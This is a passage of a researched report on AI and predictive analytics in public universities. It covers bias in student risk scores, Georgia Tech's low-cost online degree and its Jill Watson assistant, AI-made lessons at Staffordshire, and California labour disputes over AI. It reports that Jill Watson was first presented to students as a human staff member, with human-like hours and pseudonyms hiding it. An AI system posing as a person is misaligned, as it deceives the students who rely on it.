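None of the four removed the gaps. The researchers tested their own models, not a product that universities buy, and the students are now about 40. The survey also includes almost nobody who started college as an older adult, because everyone in it was in school together in 2002.

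A study of Virginia's community colleges seems to contradict these results. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023; published in a policy journal in 2025), Bird, Castleman and Song built one model to predict whether students would pass a course with at least a C and another to predict whether they would earn a degree or certificate within six years. They concluded that Black students would get too little help if colleges used the models to allocate it.

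Both findings can hold at once. On the kind of measure Gándara and colleagues used, the Virginia model also looks harsher on Black students. Among students who did not pass a course, it identified about 60 per cent of Black students and 52 per cent of White students. But Black students passed less often (69 per cent against 80), so a larger share of them had low scores and would fall below any cut-off. An adviser with limited time also needs to know whether the students just below the cut-off need help more than those just above it.

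The scores were too optimistic for Black students at that point. If a college helped the 30 per cent of students with the lowest scores in the course model, 54 per cent of the White students on the list would have passed anyway, compared with 47 per cent of the Black students. Some Black students just off the list were therefore at greater risk than some White students on it. Correcting this for a list of the lowest tenth would have added 23 per cent more Black students and removed 14 per cent of the White students.

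These models did not use race. Adding it reduced the bias in the course model but increased it in the degree model, so neither including nor excluding race reliably reduces bias. The bias was more than twice as large for first-time students as for returning ones, probably because the college had no earlier grades for them. The scores are least reliable early on, when help is most useful.

### Older students are easier to miss

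The best recent evidence on non-traditional learners comes from *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Its model scored students on entry, before they had any college grades. It missed 43 per cent of the under-25s who were later unsuccessful, 62 per cent of those aged 25 to 35 and 67 per cent of those over 35. Centennial's rebuilt system had a similar pattern.

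The model learned, correctly, that older students usually succeed. The published rates imply that about 30 per cent of under-25s and 18 per cent of over-35s were unsuccessful. Out of every 100 students in each group, the model would identify 17 of the 30 younger students who struggle and 6 of the 18 older ones. It would miss about the same number in each group, 13 and 12, but a struggling student over 35 would have a one-in-three chance of appearing on the adviser's list, compared with a better than even chance for one under 25.

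The study could not compare students by income or by whether their parents had degrees. The college's funding data showed little beyond whether a student was Canadian or international, and the college knew first-generation status for only 47 per cent of students. A college that does not record which students are poorer cannot check whether its scores miss them.

The team also tested six ways of adjusting scores without changing the model, since colleges that buy this software usually cannot alter it. One method closed most of the age gap, missing only 12 to 16 per cent of struggling students in each age group, but it put half of all students on the list. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to make 100 calls in the first weeks of term. So the gap is partly a result of short lists, and a college with more advisers could contact more students and miss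 fewer of those who are struggling, whatever their age.

Another method improved one standard measure of fairness between men and women by predicting that nearly everyone would succeed. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men. The paper's title refers to results like this, where a fairness statistic improves while more students go without help.

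### From unequal errors to unequal help

In an invented example, a university has two groups of 500 students, and 100 in each group will leave unless someone helps them. One adviser has time to call 100 students in total and calls those on the software's list.

Students in group A came straight from school, while those in group B returned to study after years at work. The software finds 45 of the 100 students in group A who will leave, but only 25 in group B. It also lists 15 students in each group who would have stayed anyway, for a total of 60 students from group A and 40 from group B.

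If a call persuades one in five future leavers to stay, the calls keep 9 students in group A and 5 in group B. The share who leave falls to 18.2 per cent in group A and 19.0 per cent in group B, a gap of 0.8 percentage points between groups that were equally likely to leave before the calls. The adviser treated everyone on the list alike and has no reason to suspect a problem, because the 75 future leavers missed in group B were not on the list.

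### Why the same error can help or harm

Who is harmed by a mistaken score depends on what the university does with it. In Gándara's figures, the model wrongly predicted failure for 19 per cent of the Black students who went on to finish and 12 per cent of the White ones. If the university phones students with low scores, then for every hundred students in each group who go on to finish, 7 more Black students than White students get a call they did not need. The call takes adviser time, and the student may think the university expects them to fail, but it may also be useful.

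If the adviser uses the score to suggest an easier subject, those 7 students may give up engineering or mathematics degrees they would have finished. This number is only an illustration, because the study predicted whether students would earn any degree, not a degree in a particular subject. The university might not notice the harm, because a student who switches to an easier subject and graduates keeps paying fees and improves the completion rate, even if they wanted to be an engineer.

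The effect of the opposite error, predicting success for a student who will not finish, also depends on how the university uses the score. If the university uses it to decide whom to support, the student misses help they needed. In Gándara's data, this error occurred about twice as often for White students as for Black students. If the university uses the score to steer students between subjects, the error leaves the student free to try the harder subject.

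Methods for making scores fairer can go wrong in student support, because many of them treat a prediction of success as the better outcome for the student. That makes sense for admissions, but students predicted to succeed are not offered support. In *Fairness Theatre*, one method was meant to help international students, the smaller group, by changing more of their predictions to success. The share of struggling international students it missed rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

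### The case for using scores

Without a score, advisers usually help whoever asks. Students whose parents went to university are more likely to know that advisers exist and what to ask them for. A list based on records can include students who have never contacted an adviser. The table uses the invented university again, with 100 calls in each row. In the second row, 80 of the students who ask are from group A and 20 are from group B, and half of them would leave without a call.

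| How the adviser chooses | Future leavers called, A and B | Students who stay because of the call, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 and 10 | 2 and 2 |
| Whoever asks first | 40 and 10 | 8 and 2 |
| Risk score | 45 and 25 | 9 and 5 |

The score is unfair to group B but still helps it more than either alternative does. Only the random calls leave no gap between the groups, but they keep just 4 students enrolled in total, compared with 14 using the score.

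There is evidence that a model can be fairer than the method it replaces. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* compared placing new students in courses by test scores with placing them by an algorithm. Placement by test scores discriminated substantially more against Black and Hispanic students. Students placed by the algorithm earned more college credits, at a lower cost to themselves and the government. Placement is a form of steering, so steering by a model is not always worse for disadvantaged students.

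The evidence that support scores keep students enrolled is weaker. The advising trial raised graduation rates only at Georgia State, and Schechtman and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools in which risk scores had small effects.

A university could also try something simpler than scoring individuals. Centennial's models relied heavily on facts about the programme, such as its length and type of qualification, and in Wisconsin, models based on communities predicted about as well as models based on individual pupils. A university could use its existing records to find the programmes that lose the most students and send an adviser to every class in them. This would reach students who never ask for help, including the over-35s whom the scores tend to miss, without labelling anyone. But advisers would also spend time on many students who are doing well, which risk scores are meant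 to avoid.

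## A cheap online degree with an AI teaching assistant: Georgia Tech

Risk scores help a university ration its staff's time. Georgia Tech, another public university in Atlanta, runs a degree that needs much less staff time per student. In 2014 it began teaching its master's in computer science online for about $7,000, using recorded lectures and very large classes. Two years later Ashok Goel, one of its professors, added an AI teaching assistant called Jill Watson to answer students' questions. By then the degree was already cheap and earning more than it cost to run.

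### Price, size and staffing

The table compares tuition for ten three-credit courses at Georgia Tech's autumn 2026 prices. The campus figures use the hourly rate for part-time study.

| Student's home | Online degree | Campus master's |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $6,810 | $18,210 |
| Another state | $7,080 | $40,230 |
| Abroad | $7,440 | $41,370 |

Online students also pay a fee each term, $212 for one course or $531 for two. A Georgia resident who takes one course a term pays $893 each term and $8,930 for the whole degree. In autumn 2025 the fee was a flat $129 for every online student, according to Georgia Tech's *Online Master of Science in Computer Science (OMSCS) Tuition and Fees*. Since then the bill has risen by 11 per cent for a resident taking one course and by 28 per cent for a resident taking two.

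In autumn 2020 the degree had 10,580 students, according to Georgia Tech (2020). Around the programme's tenth anniversary, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported nearly 23,000 students across all the university's online master's degrees. If computer science kept its 2020 share of about two-thirds, it would have had about 15,500 students.

People still do most of the teaching. Professors get $20,000 for creating a course and $10,000 each time they teach it, according to *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019). Each human teaching assistant looks after about 50 students, comments on their assignments and answers questions in an online forum. In Goel's course on AI, software helps mark students' programs, and about a hundred small tutoring programs check their answers to practice problems. Students review each other's work, and the human assistants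 mark the assignments and exams. Jill Watson answers some forum questions.

The diploma does not mention that the student studied online. Markers who did not know who was studying online gave the online students slightly better final exam grades than campus students on the same course. Goodman and colleagues warn that the online students may have known more at the start. Of the online students who began in 2014, 62 per cent were still enrolled two years later.

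### Whether the students would have studied anyway

The average online applicant was 34 years old and the average campus applicant 24. Nearly 90 per cent of online applicants named a current employer. AT&T, the telephone company that helped to pay for the programme, employed a tenth of them, and the next most common employers were Microsoft, Intel, IBM and the US Air Force. But 44 per cent were the only applicant from their workplace. About 70 per cent of online applicants were American, compared with 8 per cent of campus applicants. Of the nearly 18,000 people who applied to either version, fewer than 0.2 per cent applied to both.

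These differences suggest that the online degree attracted new people, and the first admissions round happened to let Goodman and colleagues test this. To keep the first intake small, the admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grade average, highest first, and stopped after finding about 500 suitable people, the last of whom had an average of 3.26 out of 4. Applicants did not know about this cutoff, so those just above and just below it were alike in almost everything except their chance of a place. The officer later read the remaining applications and admitted some of those applicants too, which left people just above the cutoff about 20 percentage points more likely to get in eventually than those just below it.

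Goodman and colleagues looked up every applicant in a national register of college enrolment. They fitted one straight line to the applicants below 3.26 and another to those above it, and measured the jump between the two lines at that cutoff. Enrolment in the online degree jumped by about 20 percentage points, and so did enrolment in any degree anywhere. If the online degree had only replaced other courses, applicants just below the cutoff would have enrolled elsewhere more often than those just above it, but they did not.

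Dividing the jump in total enrolment by the jump in admissions gives the share of these borderline students who would otherwise not have enrolled in any degree. In one version of the calculation, that share is 95 per cent (18.0 divided by 18.9), but the margin of error is wide enough that the true share could plausibly be as low as 45 per cent. Even that would be a large effect for a master's degree. The result held when the researchers left out AT&T's employees, but it covers only the first intake and people with grades near the admissions cutoff.

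A survey of the first applicants, which 38 per cent answered, suggests that not having to commute or move mattered more to them than price. Among respondents, 69 per cent rated the former extremely important and 53 per cent gave cost the same rating. Employers were also expected to help, with 63 per cent of respondents saying theirs would pay part of the bill.

### How Jill Watson answers a question

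Goel's online class wrote more than 12,000 forum posts in autumn 2016, against fewer than 2,000 from the campus class, and many of the questions were the same every term. Goel and Polepeddi built the first version of the assistant with IBM's software and describe it in *Jill Watson* (2018). The assistant held questions and answers from earlier terms, sorted into categories. It assigned each new question a category and posted the stored answer only if its confidence in the match was above 97 per cent. That cut-off does not measure accuracy. The assistant answered only a small share of questions, but almost always correctly.

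Goel listed Jill Watson among the teaching staff and did not at first tell students that it was software. In later terms the human assistants used pseudonyms so that nobody could identify the software by looking up names. Jill Watson checked the forum only between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., partly to imitate a person's hours, so a student working at 2 a.m. got no faster help than before.

Goel has since written that this version was biased, because the mix of students in earlier classes skewed the questions it learned from. A 2019 version read course documents instead. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) reports that it could handle 95 per cent of valid questions, that 92 per cent of its answers were correct, and that setting it up for a new class took less than ten hours of work.

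The present design uses ChatGPT to write the answers. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Jill Watson*, explain how it works. Before term starts, the software cuts the syllabus, textbook, slides and lecture transcripts into overlapping passages of about 100 words. It stores each one with a summary and a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then, for each question:

1. It fills in whatever the student left out, so that "When is it due?" becomes a question about a particular assignment.
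2. It sorts the question by type and turns away anything unrelated to the course.
3. It finds the 20 passages closest in meaning and gives ChatGPT the best five. ChatGPT has instructions to use nothing else, to cite the document and page, and to admit it if the answer is not there.
4. If those five passages don't contain the answer, it tries the next five, and so on to the twentieth.
5. ChatGPT checks whether the passages support what it has written. If they don't, the student sees a warning to check the answer.

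A separate filter blocks abusive questions and replies. The assistant works from only a few passages at a time, so it cannot summarise a whole chapter unless the text already includes a summary.

### Accuracy and grades

Taneja and colleagues tested this version of Jill Watson with 150 questions that four students wrote about an AI course, some deliberately unanswerable. It passed 115, compared with 47 for OpenAI's tool for answering questions about documents and 39 for the old Jill Watson. The reviewers thought two of the new version's wrong answers could have harmed a student, compared with 17 from OpenAI's tool. The new version and OpenAI's tool both ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, so such an assistant could probably do better today.

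In *The Return of Jill Watson* (April 2024), Goel reports that the assistant was more than 90 per cent accurate on most questions about textbooks but only 75 to 80 per cent accurate on questions about the syllabus. Students check the syllabus for deadlines and rules about late work, and a wrong answer about these does the most damage to those who plan study around shifts and have no classmates nearby to ask.

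The best evidence on grades comes from an autumn 2023 experiment in which Goel's team randomly divided an online AI class of more than 600 students into sections with and without Jill Watson. Everyone could still use ordinary ChatGPT. About 66 per cent of the students with Jill Watson got an A and 3 per cent got a C, compared with 62 per cent and 7 per cent of the others. Goel finds the differences intriguing but says they are small enough to call for caution.

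If the sections had 300 students each, 12 more students got an A and 12 fewer got a C in the section with the assistant. Chance alone would produce a gap that big in A grades about three times in ten, and in C grades about one time in forty. However, the gap in C grades is one of several comparisons the team could have made. *Jill Watson* (2024), a leaflet from Georgia Tech's Design Intelligence Lab, reports that significantly more students in the section with the assistant completed the course, but doesn't give the size of the difference.

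The trial also asked students what they thought of the course. *Does Jill Watson Increase Teaching Presence?* reports a small improvement in how well organised they found it and how connected they felt to other people. Goel found no clear effect on whether they felt they were thinking more deeply about the material.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than most universities have for their chatbots. The gain in A grades is about as large as the gain in A and B grades that Georgia State got by texting reminders. But the evidence comes from one class of graduate students, and Goel does not break the results down by age, income or working hours. The developers ran the evaluation themselves and have a commercial interest. According to a Georgia Tech news story from September 2025, the team works under a start-up, Beyond Question, and is developing a version for a course from the publisher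 Wiley.

Later comparisons are weaker. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (Bai, Thajchayapong and Goel, 2026) describes software that compares the final scores of students who used Jill Watson with those of students who did not. Students chose whether to use Jill Watson, so any difference could arise because keener students were more likely to use it. The same problem applies to SAMI, another of Goel's tools, which introduces online students to classmates with similar interests. SAMI users felt more comfortable talking to others than non-users did, but the difference in sense of belonging between the two groups could be due to chance.

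*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026) presents a newer system that works with pictures as well as text. The team has since built it into Jill Watson, and Georgia Tech used it in the online AI course in autumn 2025. The 2023 grade results therefore come from an earlier version that students no longer use, which lacked the page citations and warnings.

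### Whether AI or size keeps the price low

The timing suggests that the programme's size, rather than its AI teaching assistant, keeps tuition low. Tuition was about $7,000 at the start, two years before the assistant, Jill Watson, existed, and it is about $7,000 now. In 2015 the programme brought in about $2 million more than it spent. AT&T had provided roughly $4 million in start-up money, much of which went on producing courses at about $300,000 each.

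An online class can spread that cost over far more students than a lecture room holds. The table uses Goodman and colleagues' figures for course production, professors' pay and the number of teaching assistants. It assumes that Georgia Tech uses a course ten times before remaking it and pays each human assistant $5,000 a term. It leaves out administration and technology costs.

| Cost per student for one course | Class of 30 | Class of 300 |
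|---|---|---|
| Producing the course | $1,000 | $100 |
| Professor | $333 | $33 |
| Human teaching assistants | $167 | $100 |
| Total | $1,500 | $233 |

A Georgia resident pays $681 in tuition for the course. Increasing enrollment from 30 students to 300 saves $1,267 per student. If Jill Watson took over a fifth of the human assistants' work and Georgia Tech cut their hours to match, the university would save another $20 per student. Goel and Polepeddi wanted Jill Watson to answer routine questions so that the human assistants could give better replies to harder ones, and they did not propose cutting the assistants' hours.

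Teaching online does not by itself make a degree cheap. Clemson University, a public university in South Carolina, also offers a ten-course online master's in computer science, but Coursera's *Master of Science in Computer Science* lists its tuition at $20,280, nearly three times Georgia Tech's. Georgia Tech set its price and entry requirements partly to attract large numbers of students. It admitted 61 per cent of online applicants, compared with 13 per cent of on-campus applicants.

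AI could matter more where classes are too large for any human help. In spring 2017, the for-credit online section of Georgia Tech's introductory programming course had 45 students and three human assistants. The free version had more than 40,000 students and no human assistants. Goel and Polepeddi calculated that giving those students the usual support would take 800 assistants, more than all the other computing classes at Georgia Tech employed. Without an AI assistant these students would get no help, so a tool that gets one syllabus question in five wrong may still be worth having.

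### Adult learners in Georgia's technical colleges

Georgia Tech leads the National AI Institute for Adult Learning and Online Education (AI-ALOE), a research group with funding from the National Science Foundation. Since spring 2022, AI-ALOE has been testing its tools in the state's technical colleges, two-year public institutions that train people for work. Two of the tools are available to any instructor at these colleges, according to the Technical College System of Georgia. Apprentice gives practice in algebra and in the calculations nurses need, and SMART comments on students' written summaries. Instructors can also request Jill Watson, which was first used in these colleges in an English class at Wiregrass Georgia Technical College in autumn 2023.

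*Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning* (Reddig, Morris and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 focus groups and other records from seven of the institute's tools. Students asked for tools that work on a phone and without a strong internet connection. One person described posting a question at 3 a.m. and waiting until eight or nine for a reply. Students also worried about who would see what they typed, especially when another company's model was involved. One of the guidelines is that AI should add to human instructors, not replace them.

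Reddig and colleagues also report that students did better on in-class tests after using Apprentice, and that those who received SMART's feedback wrote better. Courses with Jill Watson had higher average grades and kept more students than comparison sections. Most of these results are associations from separate small studies, in which instructors often worked closely with the researchers. An ordinary college that just switched the tools on might see smaller gains. Jill Watson's students were mostly between 20 and 35, while Apprentice's ranged from 21 to 65.

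Jill Watson's reach is still modest. Basu, Brown and colleagues counted 1,102 students in 24 class sections at several institutions since autumn 2023. Those students had asked more than 17,000 questions, or about 15 each. At an AI-ALOE webinar, Sean Strickland, who teaches cybersecurity at Wiregrass, said that students hesitated less and worked more independently. His impression fits what the focus groups wanted, but it does not show whether more students finished.

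The technical colleges may not repeat the results of the master's degree. Goodman and colleagues review earlier studies in which online teaching generally led to worse results than in-person teaching, particularly for weaker students such as those at community colleges. The master's students had already completed one degree, and most had jobs.

### Who is left out

The online master's is open only to people with a first degree, preferably in computing or a related subject and with good grades, though the university considers others case by case. Many of the adults who most need cheap education therefore cannot apply. Among American applicants, 13 per cent were women and 17 per cent were Black or Hispanic, much the same as on campus. The online applicants came from colleges with slightly more low-income students (23 per cent against 20), so the degree may reach people with somewhat lower incomes.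 The university has no data on applicants' family income to confirm this.

Students also need a reliable connection, because lectures are videos, class discussion takes place on a forum and supervised exams happen at a time they book. Jill Watson's written answers use very little data, but they help only students who can also watch the lesson they are asking about. Georgia State's text messages help students with a weak signal more.

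Lack of free time may exclude more people than lack of money. Georgia Tech tells students to expect about 18 hours of coursework a week. They can watch the lectures whenever they like, but assignments have the same deadlines as on campus. Over the six or seven terms the degree usually takes, the coursework adds up to about 1,500 hours. For someone who could otherwise earn $20 an hour, that is $30,000 of lost pay, more than four times the tuition.

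## Teaching with AI-generated lessons: the University of Staffordshire

In November 2025, the Guardian reported that lecturers on a coding course at the University of Staffordshire, a public university in the English Midlands, had used AI-written slides and, at times, an AI-generated voiceover. At Georgia Tech, by contrast, professors create the courses and AI answers questions about them. The 41 Staffordshire students were on a government-funded apprenticeship programme, in which people study while they work, and some had joined to change careers. One student feared that the university had run the programme "in the cheapest way possible".

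### The complaints and the university's replies

Students recognised the AI material by its inconsistent language, suspicious file names and abrupt changes of accent, according to Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated*. Wilkins's *College Students Furious When Their Course Is Taught by AI*, a retelling of the Guardian's story for the technology site Futurism, describes a video in which a British-sounding voiceover suddenly took on a Spanish accent. Students also found much of the content generic and superficial.

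A student whom the Guardian called James complained early in the course. Gizchina's *Some UK universities are using "AI teachers" to deliver lessons* reports that in November he asked the lecturer during a class to stop using the slides. The student representative said that students had already complained, and that the university had replied that teachers could use different tools. Another student guessed that 5 per cent of the content was useful, and said students could get that from ChatGPT themselves. One lecturer admitted making a tutorial with ChatGPT at the last minute. The course leader later promised that human lecturers would teach the entire final class.

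The university defended the course's academic standards to the Guardian. The AI material stayed in use, according to Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025).

James also objected to a double standard, since he thought the university would expel students who handed in AI-generated work. Staffordshire's rules do forbid students to outsource their work to AI, while a separate policy sets out how academics may use it. The two rules can be reconciled because a student's essay is meant to show what the student can do, while a lecturer's slides are meant to teach. Students don't usually object when a lecturer teaches from someone else's textbook for the same reason. The complaint about quality is stronger, because students expect a lecturer to choose what matters and check that it is right, and these students doubted that anyone had.

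In 2026 the University of Staffordshire reported that Ofsted, the government body that inspects schools and apprenticeships in England, had found a "strong standard" in its apprenticeships and praised apprentices' professional conduct. But the inspection covered the whole apprenticeship programme, so it is weak evidence about one coding module. The university has taught more than 6,300 apprentices since 2015, in fields that include healthcare, policing and engineering.

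### How much was AI, and did it save money?

Nobody has published a figure for how much of the module AI produced. Human lecturers were present, since James could ask one of them to stop using the slides, although Futurism's headline said AI taught the course "instead of a professor". The larger claims about AI's role rest on students' impressions. The flaws in the slides do not show how much work the lecturers put in, because a lecturer who corrects an AI-drafted slide may still miss an American spelling.

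The university needed to save money. In November 2023 it put more than 100 jobs at risk, including up to 65 academic posts, or over a tenth of its academic staff, according to the University and College Union's statement *Vow to fight plans to cull 1 in 10 academic jobs* (2023). Eight of the posts were in the school of digital technologies and the arts. On 9 October 2025 the university opened a consultation on further cuts. A spokesperson told Daily Focus that 95 per cent of its 1,248 staff would be unaffected, which means about 62 would be affected. BBC News' *University planning to make further staff cuts* describes another round of 40 redundancies among administrative and technical staff.

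None of this proves that managers told lecturers to use AI, or that they cut teaching hours because of it. The remark about the last-minute tutorial would fit either an overworked lecturer or one who had started preparing it too late.

The possible saving is small. If AI cut the time a lecturer needs to prepare each of ten lectures from eight hours to two, it would save 60 hours, worth £2,400 at an assumed £40 an hour, or about £59 for each of the 41 students. If the weaker slides then led each student to spend two hours looking for a better explanation elsewhere, the class would lose 82 hours, more than the lecturer gained. The students' hours do not appear in the university's accounts. If the lecturer instead spent the 60 hours going through students' code with them, each student would get almost an hour and a half of individual teaching, and using AI slides might be worthwhile.

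There are no published grades, completion rates or comparisons with earlier classes to show which of these happened. Even if there were, results from one class of 41 would be hard to interpret. A fall in the pass rate from 80 to 70 per cent would mean about four more failures, which could easily be chance.

The AI tools are also out of date. Today's models would probably write better slides and read them in a steady accent. Students might learn more from them but would find it harder to notice that nobody had checked the material.

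### Why career-changers have more to lose

James told the Guardian that he was midway through his life and career and could not start again. "I'm stuck with this course," he said. His position is common among non-traditional learners and differs in several ways from that of an unhappy 19-year-old.

Apprentices earn a wage while they study and the state pays for their training, so a bad module costs them less money than it costs a student with a tuition loan. Their main loss is time. If a poor course delays a better job by two years, a 42-year-old and a 21-year-old may each miss the same amount of extra pay. But with retirement at 67, the delay uses up 8 per cent of the older person's remaining career and about 4 per cent of the younger one's. The older student is also more likely to have given up sleep or time with their children to study.

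Apprentices also find it harder to get a second chance at a degree. Someone who has used one state-funded place may not get another, and an employer that has released a member of staff to study for two years may not agree to do it again. A full-time student who dislikes a course can apply to another university, but an apprentice's place also depends on an employer, so leaving the course can mean changing jobs. Moving to another city is difficult for anyone with a mortgage or a child at school.

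Apprentices also have less bargaining power as customers. The Staffordshire apprentices had paid no tuition, so they could not ask for a refund. Semafor mentions a student at Northeastern University, a private university in Boston, who demanded one after finding that a professor had used ChatGPT.

The Northeastern complaint shows that AI-made teaching material isn't confined to universities that are short of money. But Staffordshire has many students for whom equity is a concern. According to its slides for the University Vocational Awards Council (UVAC, 2026), apprentices make up more than 10 per cent of its students, and a newspaper guide ranked it second in the country for social inclusion. If universities like Staffordshire cut preparation time and richer ones do not, the gap between institutions will grow.

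### Chatbots and counsellors at Sacramento State

Disputes over AI doing staff work have gone furthest at California State University (CSU), which bought ChatGPT for everyone in its system. Local News Matters reported in June 2026 that even there, few examples exist of the university trying to replace faculty work with generative AI. The best-documented example is from the Sacramento campus, and the two sides disagree about most of it.

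The California Faculty Association, the union for CSU's professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches, filed a complaint with the state labour board. It alleged that Alexander Sidorkin, then the campus's chief AI officer, had done three things:

- Sidorkin had created a mental health chatbot and linked to it with the remark that AI is better than nothing when no counsellor is available.
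- Sidorkin had built a tool to interpret the union's own contract, which gave wrong answers. CSU withdrew it when the union objected.
- Sidorkin had invited professors to send in their course materials and receive a customised tutoring bot.

Sidorkin denies having made a mental health bot and says he only recommended ChatGPT to students who could not find a counsellor. CSU's chancellor's office also said no bot had done any counselling. Sidorkin says about 18 professors sent material for the tutoring bots on the first day, before campus leaders told him to retract the offer. So some faculty wanted the bots, although their union saw them as a threat to faculty work.

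Sidorkin's argument about counselling may be right for a student who needs help immediately. But a student's chance of finding a counsellor depends partly on how many the university employs, and a webpage that recommends ChatGPT makes a shortage easier to tolerate. Better-off students can pay for private therapy, so a shortage hurts them less. CSU also had financial problems at the time, and Sacramento State abolished the post of chief AI officer during a wave of layoffs.

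The parties settled in March 2026. The campus agreed to negotiate with the union before introducing autonomous bots whose main purpose is to do faculty work or evaluate faculty. The California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* adds that the university promised to give notice of AI that affects faculty work and to list all its uses of AI by the end of May. The union also says the labour board ruled in its favour before the settlement, but Local News Matters reports only that the sides settled and the union withdrew its complaint.

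These cases show little about how often AI does the work of teaching or support staff at public universities. They became public because students talked to a newspaper and a union filed a complaint. A lecturer who quietly generates a term's slides leaves no public record, and neither does a university that decides not to replace a tutor who has left. Informal use is probably common. Sidorkin says dozens of faculty at Sacramento State alone have built chatbots for their courses, though these do not necessarily replace anybody.

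### SB 928 and the union's contract dispute

California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 928, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 27 August 2026. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026). The instructor of record for a California State University (CSU) course, the person formally responsible for the course and its grades, must now be a human who meets CSU's rules for faculty. So must anyone who holds a faculty post, including part-time lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches.

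The law expressly allows CSU employees to use AI tools to help run the university and provide services to students. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026), an analysis for legislators, records no opposition, and CSU took no position.

Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the bill, had already written two similar laws for California's community colleges. Assembly Bill 2370 (2024) requires the instructor of record to be a qualified person. Senate Bill 241 (2025) extends the requirement to other staff, including counsellors, librarians and apprenticeship instructors. The three laws cover the less selective parts of California's public system, but not the University of California.

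The faculty union co-sponsored SB 928 and has given at least $3.4 million to candidates for state office since 2020. Its president, Margarita Berta-Ávila, said in a release from Senator Sabrina Cervantes's office that institutions face growing pressure to use bots instead of qualified faculty. Kevin Wehr, the union's chief negotiator, told CalMatters that the union was trying to stay ahead of a fast-changing technology.

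CSU gave up very little when the bill passed, because it had already agreed in contract talks that AI cannot be an instructor of record. California Faculty Association's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the union's proposal of 29 June, contains that rule and a much broader one, that CSU "shall not assign or reassign" other faculty work to AI. Ten days later, in California State University's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), management accepted the first rule and refused the second. It also refused to rule out using AI to evaluate or monitor faculty.

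The union also wanted the agreement to be an article in the contract, while CSU offered a memorandum of "general, aspirational principles" that creates no new rights and expires with the contract. Both drafts include a one-time fund of $2.5 million for training faculty in AI, which is about $86 for each of the 29,000 people the union represents and less than a fifth of what CSU pays OpenAI each year.

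In a separate case before the labour board, the union says CSU should have negotiated before launching its whole AI programme in February 2025. A judge will propose a decision after the hearing, and either side can appeal, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA's PERB Hearing on Management's AI Initiative Now Underway*.

The contract dispute has since escalated. About 97 per cent of voting members authorised a strike, and on 3 December 2026 the union announced that it would strike from 1 February 2027 until there is a contract (Farzan, 2026, *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1*). Pay and academic freedom are also at issue. The union cannot strike until a fact-finding process ends, and a fact-finding hearing is due on 10 December. CSU says a strike would disrupt teaching and hurt students. The effect would probably be greatest on those who need one particular course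 to finish their degrees.

### Would such a law protect poorer students?

On a plain reading, SB 928 stops CSU from giving a job to a machine but still allows it to have fewer people in those jobs. The table applies the text to five changes that a campus short of money might consider.

| Change | Does SB 928 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot teaches a course with no human in charge | Yes |
| A chatbot takes a counsellor's post | Yes |
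| A lecturer teaches from AI-written slides with an AI voiceover | No |
| AI marks the assignments and the class grows from 30 students to 120 | No |
| Five of ten counsellors leave and a webpage recommends ChatGPT | No |

Staffordshire would have complied with the law, because its course had human lecturers. A campus that merged four classes of 30 into one of 120 would also comply. If each lecturer had spent 60 hours a term on marking and individual help, the merger would cut the time per student from two hours to half an hour, because only one lecturer would remain. AI might return marked work faster, but struggling students would lose the most from having less of a lecturer's time, as they do when advisers take on larger caseloads.

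Patrick Oberle, a geographer at Sacramento State, fears that campuses will encourage professors to hand grading to AI and then enlarge their classes. This has not happened in any formal way. But CSU cut 1,430 course sections and more than 1,200 positions in a single year, according to a chancellor's office count reported in World Socialist Web Site's *Following strike vote, the future of higher education is at stake* (2026). The site, which is openly partisan, also reports that management has rejected every union proposal to limit workload. A workload limit would do more to protect the time lecturers have for each student than a rule about who holds the title of lecturer.

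The law still has some value for poorer students. It guarantees that a qualified person answers for every grade, so a student whom a program has marked wrongly has someone to go to. Such a rule is also easier to pass while nobody wants to break it than during a budget crisis. But if AI becomes able to teach a whole course well, the law would keep CSU from offering a very cheap one to adults who cannot afford or attend anything else. For now that drawback looks small, because a single professor can be in charge of an online course for thousands.

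Unions elsewhere have sought protection through contracts. At Eastern Illinois University, a public university, a 2026 agreement bars layoffs of union members "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to the American Federation of Teachers' list of contract wins (AFT, 2026). Unlike SB 928, the clause also protects members against cuts to their hours. But it does not stop the university from leaving posts empty when people retire, and the union would struggle to prove that AI directly caused a layoff. In Britain, UCU published principles in March 2026 that AI must never erode job security or deskill academic work, but they do not bind employers.

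Neither side's draft at CSU would do much for students with a complaint like James's. Both bar faculty from using AI "to replace faculty-led instruction", which might rule out a lecture that AI writes and reads aloud. Both also defend a professor's freedom to use AI in preparing classes, much as Staffordshire did when it answered the student representative. CSU's draft goes further than the union's in asking faculty to disclose their use of AI, subject to campus policy. Neither draft limits class sizes or gives students a way to object to the material.

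## Supervising exams by phone and checking essays by software

The Staffordshire apprentices objected to AI in the material their lecturers gave them, but universities also use AI to check what students hand in. The University of South Africa (Unisa), a public distance university with more than 400,000 students according to SABC News, supervises many of its exams through an app on the student's own phone. This is remote proctoring, in which software on a student's device does some of an invigilator's work. Australian Catholic University (ACU), which is publicly funded, checked essays with an AI detector until March 2025. Both tools make mistakes, and students have to sort out most of them.

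### Why Unisa gave up its exam halls

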